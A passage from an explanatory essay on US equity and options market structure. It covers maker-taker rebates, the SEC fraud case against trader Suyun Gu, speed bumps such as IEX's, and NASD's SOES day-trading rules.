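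A milder reform survived, a requirement the SEC adopted in 2024 that every fee and rebate be determinable at the time of the trade. The law firm Katten explains that exchanges had been applying tier discounts at the end of the month, so nobody knew the exact fee when a trade took place. An exchange can comply by basing this month's rates on last month's volume. Brokers would then know what each trade costs but would still have a reason to reach the next tier.

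### Suyun Gu's trades with himself

Anyone who trades with himself can collect a rebate without supplying anything to other traders. Normally this loses money, because he also pays the fee, which is usually larger than the rebate. In early 2021 Suyun Gu, who had once developed trading systems, found a way to have someone else pay the fee.

Gu traded options, which have their own maker-taker fees. The SEC's complaint against him (2021) describes two kinds of retail broker. One kind passes exchange fees and rebates on to its customers. The other sends its orders to a wholesale market maker, which pays any exchange fee, and the customer pays nothing. Gu placed a resting order through the first kind of broker and then traded against it through the second.

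Fortune (2021) reported that Gu got the idea from Vlad Tenev, the chief executive of the broker Robinhood, who had told a congressional hearing about the firm's free options trading. Gu opened an account the next day and tested the strategy with small trades.

He chose put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a set price, on "meme stocks" that were popular on social media. On March 4, 2021, for example, he traded puts for selling Rocket Companies shares at $5, on a day when the stock closed at $26.86. Hardly anyone else wanted such options, so his buy and sell orders were likely to be matched with each other. At 1:07:54 p.m. he placed an order to sell 500 contracts through the first broker, and eight seconds later he placed an order to buy them through the second. He then reversed the trade in two parts. After 35 seconds he had no new position and had earned $430 in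 rebates.

The exchange charged 50 cents a contract and, at its highest volume tier, paid 53 cents to attract orders. For each contract, the money moved as follows:

| Party | Gain or loss per contract |
|---|---|
| Gu, before commissions | +43 cents |
| Broker that passed on the rebate | +10 cents |
| Exchange | −3 cents |
| Wholesale market maker | −50 cents |

Gu switched on a setting at the first broker that automatically sent his orders to whichever exchange paid the highest rebate.

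Both brokers froze his accounts on March 4, two weeks after he began. He started again three weeks later, using accounts in other people's names, hiding his location behind remote servers and misleading brokers about his strategy. By mid-April he had made about 11,430 trades with himself, covering 2.9 million contracts. The trades brought in at least $1.37 million in rebates, of which he kept at least $668,671 after commissions and fees. His friend Yong Lee made $51,334 in the same way.

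Gu told SEC staff that maker-taker fees exist to promote liquidity (the ready supply of orders to trade against) and that his "intent was to trade against [him]self". He argued that this was illegal only if someone meant to manipulate the market or create a false one. The SEC charged both men with fraud, saying that the trades had distorted volume in some options and drawn other people into trading them. Lee settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and agreed to give up his profit, plus interest, and pay a $25,000 penalty.

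On September 6, 2024, a federal judge ruled against Gu without a trial, according to *SEC Wins Suit Against Trader Who Reaped 'Maker-Taker' Fees* (Perera, 2024). Investment Executive reported that the court later ordered him to pay $1.3 million, made up of $621,000 in profits, an equal penalty and interest.

Gu's orders met the exchange's conditions for a rebate, as did the trading firm's in the first example. The two cases differed in who took the other side of the trade, which could not be seen from either order. The brokers could see each customer's trading pattern, and they were the first to stop him.

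### Charging for messages

A rebate pays traders for one kind of order. A rule-maker can also discourage excessive orders by charging for each message or limiting how many orders a firm may send for each one that trades. The European Union's MiFID II, for example, requires exchanges to be able to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to trades.

Suppose an exchange allows 100 orders per trade and charges one cent for each order above that. A firm that sends 1,000 orders for every trade would owe $9 per trade. If its average trade is 100 shares, a rebate of 0.2 cents per share brings in only 20 cents, so the firm has to cancel far fewer orders or leave the exchange.

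The charge applies equally to an honest market maker, which has to replace its orders whenever the market moves. If each update costs money, the market maker will either update less often and risk trading at an out-of-date price, or set a wider spread to cover the cost. With a wider spread, investors would pay for the reduction in messages.

Trade shredding would also defeat a limit on the order-to-trade ratio. A firm that splits one trade of 1,000 shares into ten trades of 100 can send ten times as many orders without breaching the limit. An exchange could prevent this by counting shares instead of trades, but the rule would then favor firms that make large trades.

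### The case for rebates

Exchanges and market makers say that rebates improve prices for everyone. A market maker that expects a rebate can bid slightly more or sell for slightly less, which narrows the spread. Virtu, a high-speed trading firm, told the SEC in 2018 that this also benefits small investors, whose orders often trade off-exchange at prices based on the best displayed bid and offer. Rebates also help exchanges compete with private venues, which handled 34% of stock trading when the SEC adopted its fee experiment that December.

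Nasdaq still defends rebates on these grounds. Its executive Kevin Kennedy has called for an end to the fee cap so that exchanges can "compete with rebates" (Schmerken, 2026, *SEC's Broader Reg NMS Overhaul Could Delay Access Fee, Tick Sizes*).

The critics include institutional investors that together manage tens of trillions of dollars, according to *Appeals court sides with exchanges in U.S. SEC fee row* (McCrank, 2020). Critics object to the conflict of interest for brokers, and also say that displayed prices leave out the fees, that exchanges invent order types to exploit them, and that high fees drive trading to private venues. The last objection contradicts the exchanges' claim that rebates bring trading back.

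Some of the supposed benefit may be an illusion. Suppose a seller offers shares at $10.000 and earns a 0.2-cent rebate on each, while the buyer pays a 0.3-cent fee, for a total of $10.003 a share. If the exchange cut both the fee and the rebate by 0.2 cents, the seller would need to charge $10.002 to earn the same amount, and the buyer would still pay $10.003. The SEC later used this reasoning to argue that lower fees would leave the overall cost of trading on an exchange about the same.

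Rebates slightly subsidize an investor who buys at the best displayed offer away from the exchanges and pays no access fee. That investor pays $10.000 when rebates hold the offer down and would pay $10.002 without them. People who pay fees on exchanges fund the difference. In practice, sellers can move their prices only by a whole tick, so a 0.2-cent change would appear only as an average over many trades.

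### The experiment that never ran

The SEC decided to test these claims. In March 2018 it proposed the Transaction Fee Pilot, a randomized experiment on three groups of 1,000 stocks each. It received 150 letters, many of them from companies that did not want their own shares in the test. The version it adopted that December had two test groups of 730 stocks:

| Group | Maximum access fee | Rebates |
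|---|---|---|
| First test group | 0.1 cents | Allowed |
| Second test group | 0.3 cents | Banned |
| All other stocks | 0.3 cents | Allowed |

The pilot was to last one year, with an option for a second. The SEC would collect data for six months before it and six months after. Because stocks were assigned to groups at random, the SEC could attribute differences in spreads or in brokers' routing to the fees.

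The New York Stock Exchange and others sued, objecting that the limits would apply to exchanges but not to their off-exchange competitors, and that the SEC had admitted the pilot might raise investors' costs. In June 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington struck the pilot down. According to Edwards and Pillard, the SEC had taken no position on whether fees and rebates were harmful, and had acted only to "shock the market" and see what happened. Congress had given the SEC power to fix problems, but the SEC had not identified one, and the court wrote that agencies do not adopt rules "in search of regulatory problems to solve".

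One of the three judges wrote separately, agreeing that the SEC needed to say more about what was wrong and how its rule would help, but concluding that it may run experimental pilots without specific permission from Congress (summarized in Sherry 2020). A pilot that began with a stated problem might therefore have survived. The SEC did not run another pilot on fees, so the disagreement over rebates continued without the data that could have narrowed it.

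### A lower cap and a smaller tick

In September 2024 the SEC voted unanimously to change the rules for the whole market. It cut the access fee cap from 0.3 cents to 0.1 cents a share and introduced a half-cent tick for stocks whose average quoted spread is 1.5 cents or less. In *Reg NMS resized*, the law firm Davis Polk cites the SEC's estimate that the smaller tick would apply to almost 1,800 stocks, which account for about 66% of shares traded.

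The smaller, half-cent tick made a lower cap on fees necessary. Suppose one exchange offers shares at $10.000 and charges the buyer 0.3 cents a share, while an inverted exchange offers them at $10.005 and pays the buyer 0.3 cents a share. The first costs $10.003 after fees and the second costs $10.002, so the higher displayed price is the better deal. With a one-cent tick, the second exchange's next price would be $10.010, or $10.007 after the rebate, and the lower displayed price would be the better deal. The SEC reasoned that fees should stay below half the tick, or 0.25 cents, to prevent such reversals. Fees also had to stay above the 0.02 cents that exchanges keep. The SEC chose 0.1 cents, within the range that private trading systems already charged.

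An exchange that still kept 0.02 cents could then pay a rebate of at most 0.08 cents. For the firm in the first example, the lower cap alone would raise the success rate needed to break even from 73% to 86%, because rebates would shrink but a one-tick fall in the price would still cost a cent. In a stock with the new tick, that fall would cost only half a cent, so the firm would need a success rate of about 76%. The reform would therefore make rebate capture less profitable per share without making it much harder to break even.

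Cboe, a large competitor of Nasdaq and the NYSE, challenged the new cap along with several other exchanges. They argued that the SEC had no power to cap fees, or that if it did, it had to cap them one exchange at a time. They also said that the SEC had been unsure in 2018 about the effects of fees and had not explained why it was now confident, and they called the figure of 0.1 cents arbitrary.

The same court rejected every argument in October 2025. Garcia wrote that Congress had given the SEC broad power over the national market in 1975, and that the SEC had considered new research since the pilot. An agency could also rely on basic economic theory, because it "need not—indeed cannot—base its every action upon empirical data".

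The two rulings are consistent, because in 2024 the SEC identified problems and proposed a remedy. Oddly, though, they allowed the SEC to impose a 0.1-cent cap on every stock indefinitely after predicting the effects, but not to impose the same cap on 730 stocks for a year to measure them.

### Two delays and another review

The exchanges lost in court, but the lower cap has not taken effect. The SEC suspended it in December 2024 while the case was pending. Two weeks after the ruling, the SEC gave firms until November 2026 to comply with both the cap and the new tick.

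In February 2026 the exchange operator MEMX asked the SEC to postpone the lower fee cap for stocks that would keep the one-cent tick, and to allow higher fees, up to 0.15 cents, on those moving to a half-cent tick. On June 11 the SEC delayed all the fee and tick changes to November 2027 without deciding on MEMX's request. It said firms were already preparing for other large changes in 2026, including trading for 23 hours a day, and might make mistakes if they also had to rewrite their systems for fees and ticks. Nasdaq, the NYSE, Cboe and the main securities industry association supported a delay. The investor groups Better Markets and Healthy Markets and the broker Themis Trading opposed MEMX's request.

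The SEC also had reason to hesitate because, on the same day, it proposed to rescind Rule 611. Without that rule, brokers would no longer have to honor the best displayed price and could avoid an expensive exchange, which would weaken the original argument for capping fees. In *Statement Regarding Minimum Pricing Increments And Access Fee Caps*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) told staff to review the cap and the tick by the end of the year and consider whether to change them.

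People in the industry disagree about what to do next. Joseph Saluzzi of Themis Trading told Congress in May 2026 that the SEC should lower the cap without further delay. He said exchanges could cut their fees to 0.07 or 0.08 cents and still keep about as much per share as they do now. Robert Battalio, a finance professor at Notre Dame, proposed in Schmerken's article that exchanges display prices with fees included. The SEC could then abolish the cap. This would remove the gap between displayed and real prices, but it would also put fractions of a cent back into quotations.

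Anthony Melillo of the trading software company FlexTrade warned that the half-cent tick and lower rebates could together make market makers display fewer shares or move their orders to hidden venues.

In October 2026, Lyudvig reported in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* that proposed changes to Regulation NMS could come in early 2027. Gayed also expected the SEC to rewrite both the fee cap and the tick size, so the 2024 limits may change again before any exchange has had to follow them.

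## Speed advantages and rules that add delay

A firm that makes a fraction of a cent on each resting order can lose the profit from several trades if the price moves and it doesn't cancel one order in time. Faster traders look for these out-of-date orders and trade against them before their owners can cancel them. Traders call this sniping or latency arbitrage, named after the delay, or latency, before news from one exchange reaches another.

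### A race lost by seven microseconds

Suppose a market maker is offering 100 shares at $10.00 on exchange B, in a New Jersey data center. On exchange A, in a different data center, a large buyer buys every share offered at $10.00, and the lowest offer there becomes $10.01. The market maker on B is now asking a cent too little. The events that follow happen in microseconds, or millionths of a second.

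| Microseconds after the change on A | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The lowest offer on A rises to $10.01 |
| 185 | The news reaches a fast trader's computer next to B |
| 190 | The news reaches the market maker's computer, also next to B |
| 205 | The trader's order to buy at $10.00 reaches B and trades |
| 212 | The market maker's cancellation reaches B, too late |

If the price holds, the trader can sell the shares at $10.01 and make a dollar, less an access fee of up to 30 cents. Without the trader, the market maker would have had that dollar. The times are hypothetical but realistic. According to the Eleventh Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), discussed below, information takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centers in New Jersey.

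The trader broke no rule. In *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2022), the D.C. Circuit noted that nobody had alleged latency arbitrage was unlawful. The matching engine processed messages one at a time in order of arrival, as its rules require. Exchanges inherited those rules from trading floors, where being first usually meant a person had decided sooner. In the example, both firms saw the same public news and drew the same conclusion. Even with identical equipment, one message would have arrived before the other and won the dollar.

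Fast traders get part of their speed advantage from co-location and direct data feeds. The public consolidated feed is slower because it has to gather and combine quotations from every exchange before sending them out. Firms have also moved their algorithms from software onto specialized chips and rented space on exchange rooftops. They use microwave towers between Chicago and New Jersey because signals travel faster through air than through glass fiber.

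### Counting the losers

Researchers had trouble measuring these races because ordinary market data record only orders that changed the order book. They omit failed requests from traders who arrived too late to buy and market makers who arrived too late to cancel. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved the problem by using the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include its replies to failed requests. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where Aquilina and O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to get them. The records cover 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

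The study counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. At least one of them had to be trying to trade, so two cancellations did not count as a race. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been responding to the result of the first message. The study therefore set the time limit by adding the time the exchange took to process the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, to the 29 microseconds that the fastest traders needed to react. It capped the limit at 500 microseconds.

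| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in each of the 100 largest stocks | 537, about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Median winning margin | 46 microseconds |
| Share of trading volume in the 100 largest stocks | 22% |
| Average prize | About £2, or half a tick |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |

For an average stock among the largest 100, the day's races lasted 0.043 seconds in total. About 90% of races ended with someone trading against the order, and 10% with a successful cancellation. Sniping carried some risk, since in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later.

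The six leading firms took about 80% of the shares traded in races and supplied about 42% of them, so on balance they took money from slower participants. But they also lost races to one another. Even the fastest firms lost money, on average, on resting orders that traded in a race.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated the cost to everyone else by dividing the winners' profits by the value of trading outside races. The result was 0.53 basis points, or 53 pence on a trade of £10,000. The average effective spread, which measures what traders pay relative to the midpoint price, was just over 3 basis points. If market makers no longer had to cover losses from sniping, the spread could fall by about 17%. That figure comes from a model and had not been tested by removing the races.

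The study estimated the total prize money in British stocks at about £60 million a year and extrapolated this to $5 billion a year in stocks worldwide. Other definitions of a race gave worldwide totals between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. The Eleventh Circuit later wrote that investors lose more than $5 billion a year to latency arbitrage. That overstates the evidence, because the worldwide total rests on nine weeks of London data and some of the losers were fast trading firms rather than investors.

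The records also show that messages entered the exchange through several gateways, computers that check each message before passing it on, and that some gateways were slightly slower than others. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange second won. A firm could have improved its chances by sending copies of an order through several gateways, but the researchers found no sign of this and guessed that the exchange would easily have noticed.

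The exchange also charged a penny for each order that had to trade at once or lapse. A trader could get almost the same result for free by sending an ordinary order and then canceling it. Yet more than 90% of sniping attempts used the orders that carried the charge, perhaps because a penny was small compared with an average prize of £2.

### Whether the race does any good

Aquilina and colleagues judge the cost of latency arbitrage too small for a household to worry about when it saves for retirement, but significant for large investors. They see some truth both in the financial writer Michael Lewis's claim that the market is rigged and in a trading-industry lobby head's claim that widespread latency arbitrage is a myth. They also credit the move to electronic trading with a large fall in the overall cost of trading, most of it in the early years.

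Defenders of fast trading argue that it brings prices on different exchanges into line and that the profits are payment for this service. Mannix (2016), in *Finding – and Fixing – Flaws in Financial Market Microstructure*, replies that the benefit shrinks as the time saved shrinks. A trader who learns in a microsecond what everyone will know for free in a millisecond does little to improve prices, but may have spent heavily on equipment.

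Mannix, an economist at George Washington University, compares the result to a badly managed fishery. When officials shorten the fishing season to protect the fish stock, crews buy bigger and faster boats to catch as much as they can before it ends. If officials then restrict the boats, crews spend more on something else. This spending uses up much of the value of the fish, whichever crew catches them. The comparison suggests judging any remedy by whether it ends the race or only gives traders something new to spend money on.

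### Delays for different people

Exchanges and economists have proposed several kinds of delay. A speed bump is an intentional delay to incoming orders. Speed bumps differ in which messages they delay and who can act in the meantime.

| Remedy | Messages that wait | Length of wait | Who can change a resting order in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX's speed bump with D-Limit orders | All orders and cancellations | 350 microseconds | The exchange, using a published formula |
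| EDGA's proposal | Orders that would trade on arrival | Up to 4,000 microseconds | Any owner fast enough to react |
| Frequent batch auctions | All orders, until the next auction | Depends on the interval | Any owner, until the auction closes |

IEX, which became an exchange in 2016, sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of fiber-optic cable. Data from other exchanges bypass the coil. If exchange B in the example had used such a coil, the trader's order would have arrived at 555 microseconds and the market maker's cancellation at 562, still seven microseconds too late. But the exchange would have received the new price at about 185 microseconds, leaving it 370 microseconds to reprice the offer before the trader's order arrived.

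IEX decides when to do this by using a formula it calls the crumbling quote indicator, which uses quotations from other exchanges to predict when the best bid or offer is about to change. When it predicts a change, the indicator turns on for two milliseconds (2,000 microseconds) in that stock. During that time, IEX usually lowers the buy orders it protects by a cent and raises the sell orders by a cent. In the example, the offer would have moved to $10.01, and the trader's order to buy at $10.00 would not have traded.

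The formula is public, so a broker can work out in advance how IEX will treat an order. A fast trader can also calculate when the indicator is about to turn on and try to get an order through just before. The market maker no longer has to win the race itself, but its protection depends on how well the formula predicts price changes. When the formula misses one, the market maker's old offer remains available.

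### Citadel's case against D-Limit

At first IEX repriced only hidden orders in this way. In December 2019 it asked the SEC to approve D-Limit, short for "discretionary limit", which extended the protection to visible orders. According to The TRADE's *Citadel Securities loses 'Flash Boys' appeal*, the SEC approved it in August 2020 and IEX launched it that October. Citadel Securities, a large market maker and high-frequency trader, asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the approval.

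The main evidence for D-Limit was that 24% of the trading in IEX's displayed orders took place while the indicator was on, even though it was on for only 0.007% of the trading day, or about 1.64 seconds, in an average stock. IEX and the SEC took this as a sign that traders were targeting prices that were about to change.

Citadel offered another explanation, in which an investor's ordinary large purchase sets off the defense against snipers. Suppose an investor needs more shares than any one exchange has and sends orders to all of them at once. The orders to the other exchanges arrive first and use up the shares there while the order for IEX is still in the coil. The formula detects the change and raises IEX's offer before the investor's order arrives.

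The SEC answered that brokers can, and generally do, send their IEX orders slightly earlier so that all their orders arrive together. It added that only a few firms had the technology to aim at such brief moments. IEX also showed a similar pattern after leaving out Citadel's trades. These are good reasons to think that snipers accounted for much of the trading, but the concentration of trades does not by itself distinguish a sniper from an investor whose own order moved the price. The judges had to decide only whether the SEC had enough evidence for its conclusion, not how many of each there were, and in July 2022 they ruled that the evidence was sufficient.

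Citadel also relied on the wording of Rule 611 of Regulation NMS, which protects a displayed price only if a trader can reach it "immediately". IEX delays every order on purpose. In 2016 the SEC had interpreted "immediately" to allow a delay too short to interfere with the rule's purpose of fair and efficient access to displayed prices, and the judges accepted this interpretation. They compared IEX to a child who is told to clean her room "immediately" and blinks once more than necessary before obeying. IEX's coil has about the same effect as moving the exchange 38 miles farther away, and traders already deal with distances like that.

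Citadel objected that a delay affecting 24% of displayed trading could hardly be trivial. The judges replied that the affected trades mostly harmed the market, so losing them did not reduce anyone's fair access. The SEC's reading therefore depends on a judgment about which trades deserve protection, as well as on how many microseconds the delay lasts.

### EDGA's four milliseconds

EDGA, one of the two exchanges that had offered Hide Not Slide, proposed a longer delay in June 2019. In a notice published by the SEC, EDGA, by then owned by Cboe, described its plan as similar to the delays at two other exchanges, IEX and NYSE American. But EDGA would have delayed only orders that were about to trade against the book, so anyone who already had an order in the book could have canceled or changed it without waiting.

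EDGA based its four-millisecond delay on the distance to Chicago, where futures on stock indexes trade. When the price of a future changes, related stocks usually follow. Word of the change takes about 4.005 milliseconds to reach New Jersey by the fastest microwave link and 7.75 by fiber. A sniper using microwaves therefore learns of the change 3.745 milliseconds before a market maker using fiber. With EDGA's delay, the sniper's order could not trade until 8.005 milliseconds after the change in Chicago, so the market maker would have about a quarter of a millisecond to cancel.

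Fast traders such as Citadel opposed the plan, and so did large investors it was supposed to help, including the fund managers BlackRock and T. Rowe Price. Of the 18 outside parties and exchange representatives who had written by September 2019, three supported the plan and twelve opposed it, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Order Instituting Proceedings* (2019).

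Investors worried that quotations would disappear when they tried to use them. Suppose an investor wants 400 shares and sees 100 offered at $10.00 on each of four exchanges, including EDGA. The investor sends four orders at once, and three trade immediately while EDGA delays the fourth. Market makers on EDGA learn of those trades within about 341 microseconds and have more than 3,600 microseconds left to cancel their offer. If they do, the delay has helped them avoid trading with an ordinary customer, who then has to buy the last 100 shares at $10.01 and pay an extra dollar.

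Supporters suggested that brokers could send the EDGA order first and wait before sending the others. Opponents replied that prices might move during the wait, and that the method would not work if several exchanges had their own delays. EDGA also pointed out that its quotations would no longer have Rule 611 protection, so using the exchange would be voluntary.

In February 2020 the SEC rejected the plan because EDGA had not shown that it would avoid unfair discrimination. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020) gives several reasons. EDGA assumed, without evidence, that snipers used microwaves and market makers used fiber. It wanted to delay orders in every stock, including those with no connection to Chicago futures. It did not explain why four milliseconds was also right for races within New Jersey, where distances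 are much shorter. It provided data on only six securities without explaining why they were typical, and did not estimate how much of its trading the problem affected.

The SEC was also concerned that slower market makers might not be able to cancel their quotes within four milliseconds, so snipers could still trade against them while faster market makers were protected. EDGA said that brokers could buy software to cancel in time, but it provided no evidence of the software's cost or performance. Market makers also would not have had to offer better prices in return for the protection.

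*Cboe Speed Bump Runs Into SEC Road Block* (2020) reported that Cboe said it was "extremely disappointed" by the SEC's rejection. When the SEC approved IEX's D-Limit six months later, it emphasized how the two proposals differed. IEX's delay was about one-eleventh as long as the one proposed for EDGA, and it held up cancellations as well as new orders. IEX had also produced evidence of sniping on its own exchange. A published formula would change the price on IEX during a tiny part of the day, while market makers on EDGA could have changed their minds at any time.

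### Evidence from Canada

Both sides in the EDGA dispute cited TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange that introduced a similar one-sided delay in September 2015, holding incoming orders for a random one to three milliseconds. One academic study found that market makers became 46% more likely, on average, to withdraw quotes across several exchanges when someone began to trade. A study by Canadian regulators and the central bank found no evidence of harm to the market as a whole, but critics pointed out that it also found higher costs for some large investors.

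Citadel calculated that 70% to 80% of the volume quoted on TSX Alpha disappeared before the rest of a large order could trade with it, compared with about 30% on other inverted exchanges and 20% on maker-taker exchanges. Cboe called the analysis fundamentally flawed and cited data showing that retail and institutional orders still traded successfully when brokers adjusted to the delay. The SEC declined to rely on any of the studies because the Canadian delay was shorter and random and the two countries' markets differed.

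The findings are compatible because a delay can leave average spreads across the market unchanged while making it harder for investors with large orders to get the quantity they see displayed. Average spreads alone are therefore a poor measure of whether a speed bump helps, especially on a small exchange.

### Trading in batches

A more radical remedy is to stop processing orders one at a time. As Aquilina and colleagues explain, Budish and two other economists showed in 2015 that processing orders continuously and one at a time rewards being first, even when everyone receives the news at the same moment. The three economists proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them together at a single price.

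Suppose exchange B held an auction every tenth of a second, or every 100,000 microseconds. The trader's order would arrive at 205 microseconds and the market maker's cancellation at 212, almost always in the same interval. The exchange would apply the cancellation before matching any orders, so the trader would gain nothing from being first. The seven-microsecond lead would matter only if an auction closed between the two arrivals, about one time in 14,000.

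If the market maker did not cancel its $10.00 offer at all, several traders might want the shares. In a continuous market, the fastest would get them. In an auction, the traders would have to outbid each other, which would push the price toward $10.01. Most of the one-cent difference would then go to the market maker instead of the fastest trader.

The drawback is that everyone has to wait. An average wait of a twentieth of a second would not matter to a person saving for retirement, but it could be a problem for a firm that has to buy in one market and sell in another at the same time. A full interval in this example would also be almost 300 times as long as IEX's delay, so it would be much harder to describe as "immediate" under Rule 611. A shorter interval would reduce this problem, but a given speed advantage would matter more often.

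Mannix prefers short random delays, which the currency-trading platform ParFX already used. If each order waits for a random time much longer than seven microseconds, a seven-microsecond lead gives little advantage. But a trader could send several copies of an order and hope that one got a short wait, as with the gateways in London. The exchange would then need a rule against duplicates and a way to recognize those sent from different accounts.

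### IEX extends the model to options

In January 2025 IEX asked the SEC to approve an options exchange with the same 350-microsecond delay. US exchanges list about 11,000 stocks and similar securities but about 1.5 million options, because each stock can have options with many different prices and expiry dates. When one stock moves, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of quotes before a sniper trades against any of them.

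Market makers on the new exchange could choose to have IEX protect their quotations. IEX would apply a formula to real-time prices from eleven other exchanges to detect when an option's price was about to move against the market maker. It would then cancel the quotation or move it to the predicted new price.

The SEC approved the exchange in September 2025. Citadel, which handles about 30% of trading in options on US stocks, went to court again. It argued that nobody had shown that latency arbitrage was a problem in options, or that the formula would affect only snipers. IEX estimated that its protection would be active for less than 0.001% of the day on average, but for some options the figure could reach 0.2%. Citadel said the SEC should have asked what share of orders the protection would affect, since genuine investors might also trade most when a stock was moving.

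The Eleventh Circuit rejected the challenge on May 29, 2026, relying partly on letters from five options market makers. One spent at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to snipers, and another had left the business because of the cost of keeping up. IEX had also gathered figures showing that the number of options market makers had fallen over ten years and that their spreads had nearly doubled. Other changes in the market could have contributed to those trends, but Citadel had produced no evidence that sniping wasn't happening.

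The SEC accepted less evidence here than it had demanded from EDGA in 2020. EDGA already had an exchange and was supposed to measure the problem on it, while IEX Options had not yet opened and had no trades to measure. Citadel said the SEC could have used its own database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail, to find out how often the formula would affect retail investors, though Citadel was arguing in a separate case that the database was unlawful. The judges did not think the law required the SEC to use it. Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*, a commentary on the ruling, observed that the judges had deferred to the SEC on both whether the problem existed and whether the solution would work.

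The ruling allowed the exchange to open later in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026). OCC (2026), the clearinghouse for US options, announced in October that it would clear and settle the exchange's trades.

### Exchanges that sell speed

Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that established exchanges have little reason to compete by getting rid of sniping. Traders can buy the same stock on many exchanges, so competition keeps the exchanges' profit on each trade low. But each exchange is the only seller of direct feeds of its own data and places next to its own matching engine. Fast traders have to buy these services from every exchange where they race, and would pay much less for them if being first had no value.

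The difference can be large enough to outweigh a gain in customers. Suppose an exchange trades a billion shares a day and keeps 0.02 cents on each, or about $50 million a year. It also earns $100 million a year from speed services whose value depends on the race. If it ended the race and lost that $100 million, it would have to triple its trading volume to earn as much as before. Even if it succeeded, its rivals could copy the design and take the new customers back.

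A new exchange like IEX has no such income to lose. The behavior of IEX's rivals also fits the argument. The New York Stock Exchange and others filed a brief supporting Citadel in the D-Limit case, and three options exchanges did the same in 2026, though an exchange might oppose a competitor's new product for many reasons. EDGA fits the argument less well. Its parent company, Cboe, owned several exchanges and sold speed services, yet proposed a delay more than ten times as long as IEX's. Cboe may have been willing to risk such income on one of its exchanges to attract different customers.

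Mannix, by contrast, wants regulators to let markets run at different speeds and let competition show which designs work. If Budish and colleagues are right, competition favors the existing design, because the exchanges with the most customers also have the most to lose from changing it.

IEX's design is meant to save investors a significant cost, yet the exchange had only about 3% of US stock trading when the SEC considered its options exchange. That share does not show that the cost is small, because brokers who keep exchange rebates may have their own reasons to send orders elsewhere, and D-Limit protects only the orders that use it.

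If the SEC rescinds Rule 611, IEX will have to attract brokers who no longer need to respect its displayed prices. The dispute over the word "immediately" will also matter much less, so exchanges could more easily propose longer delays or batch auctions. They would still have to satisfy the ban on unfair discrimination, which was the SEC's reason for rejecting EDGA's plan.

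## Rules that sort traders into classes

Speed bumps and batch auctions change how an exchange handles orders. An exchange can instead give some traders worse terms than others, or exclude them from a service. To do that, it has to define the restricted group by something observable, such as how many orders an account sends or whose name is on it. A trader who profits from staying out of that group can then change whatever the exchange checks and keep trading much as before.

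### The SOES bandits

In the 1980s Nasdaq was a network of dealers with no central order book. Market makers posted their own bids and offers on a screen, and brokers traded with them by telephone or computer. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which owned Nasdaq and regulated its members, won approval in 1985 for the Small Order Execution System (SOES). SOES automatically filled small investors' orders at the best displayed price.

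Market makers could choose whether to take part in SOES, and during the crash of October 1987 many of them withdrew. Investors who telephoned them often could not get through. In June 1988 the NASD made SOES compulsory for market makers in Nasdaq's main stocks. Each had to fill at least five orders at its quoted price, and in some stocks each order could be for up to 1,000 shares. According to *The Effects of SOES on the Nasdaq Market* (1998), a study by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, nobody involved expected professional day traders to become the system's main users.

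Several small brokers soon built their business on it. They gave customers software that showed when one market maker's prices had fallen behind the others'. In the GAO's example, news arrives about a stock, and most market makers raise their quotes to $20.25 bid and $20.50 offered. One market maker is not paying attention and still offers shares at $20.00. A day trader buys 1,000 shares from that market maker through SOES, sells them to another at $20.25 and makes $250. The slow market maker learns of the trade only afterwards, and may have to fill four more orders like it, for a total loss of $1,250.

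People did this sniping at keyboards, in seconds rather than microseconds. Market makers called them "SOES bandits". Harris and Schultz (1998), in *The trading profits of SOES bandits*, found that the bandits made little on each trade but traded dozens or hundreds of times a week, and that they beat the market makers despite having less information. By September 1995, day traders accounted for 83% of the shares traded through SOES.

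### Five day trades

The NASD's first definition of these traders included a numerical test and a broader one. Its *Adoption of Rule Amendments* (1988) announced that brokers could no longer use SOES for a "professional trading account". An account qualified if it had either five or more day trades through SOES in one day or a "professional trading pattern", such as a high volume of day trades compared with its other trading. A day trade meant buying and selling the same stock on the same day in roughly the same quantity.

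Traders found that they could keep their day trades from being counted by buying through SOES and selling elsewhere, because the NASD counted a day trade only if both halves went through SOES. The general description did not help, because it also relied on counting day trades. Harris and Schultz found that these traders usually got favorable prices by selling on Instinet or on SelectNet, Nasdaq's system for sending orders to market makers.

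In October 1991 the NASD closed this gap. The NASD's *SEC Approves Rules to Curb SOES Abuse* (1991) explained that a day trade would now count if either half went through SOES, and that the NASD would treat accounts under common control as one. The effect on three hypothetical traders would have been as follows:

| One day's trading | Day trades under the 1988 text | Day trades under the 1991 rules |
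|---|---|---|
| Five purchases and five matching sales, all through SOES | 5 | 5 |
| 50 purchases through SOES and 50 matching sales elsewhere | 0 | 50 |
| Four purchases and four matching sales through SOES, in each of three related accounts | 4 in each account | 12 |

Because a trader could still stop at four day trades a day, the NASD warned that an account with fewer than five might also count as professional. It added four factors to the three it already used to recognize a professional pattern: "excessive" short-term trading, "excessive" short selling (selling borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less), a broker's power to trade for the customer, and direct access to SOES or to detailed quotations. No single factor would determine whether an account was professional.

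### "You know it when you see it"

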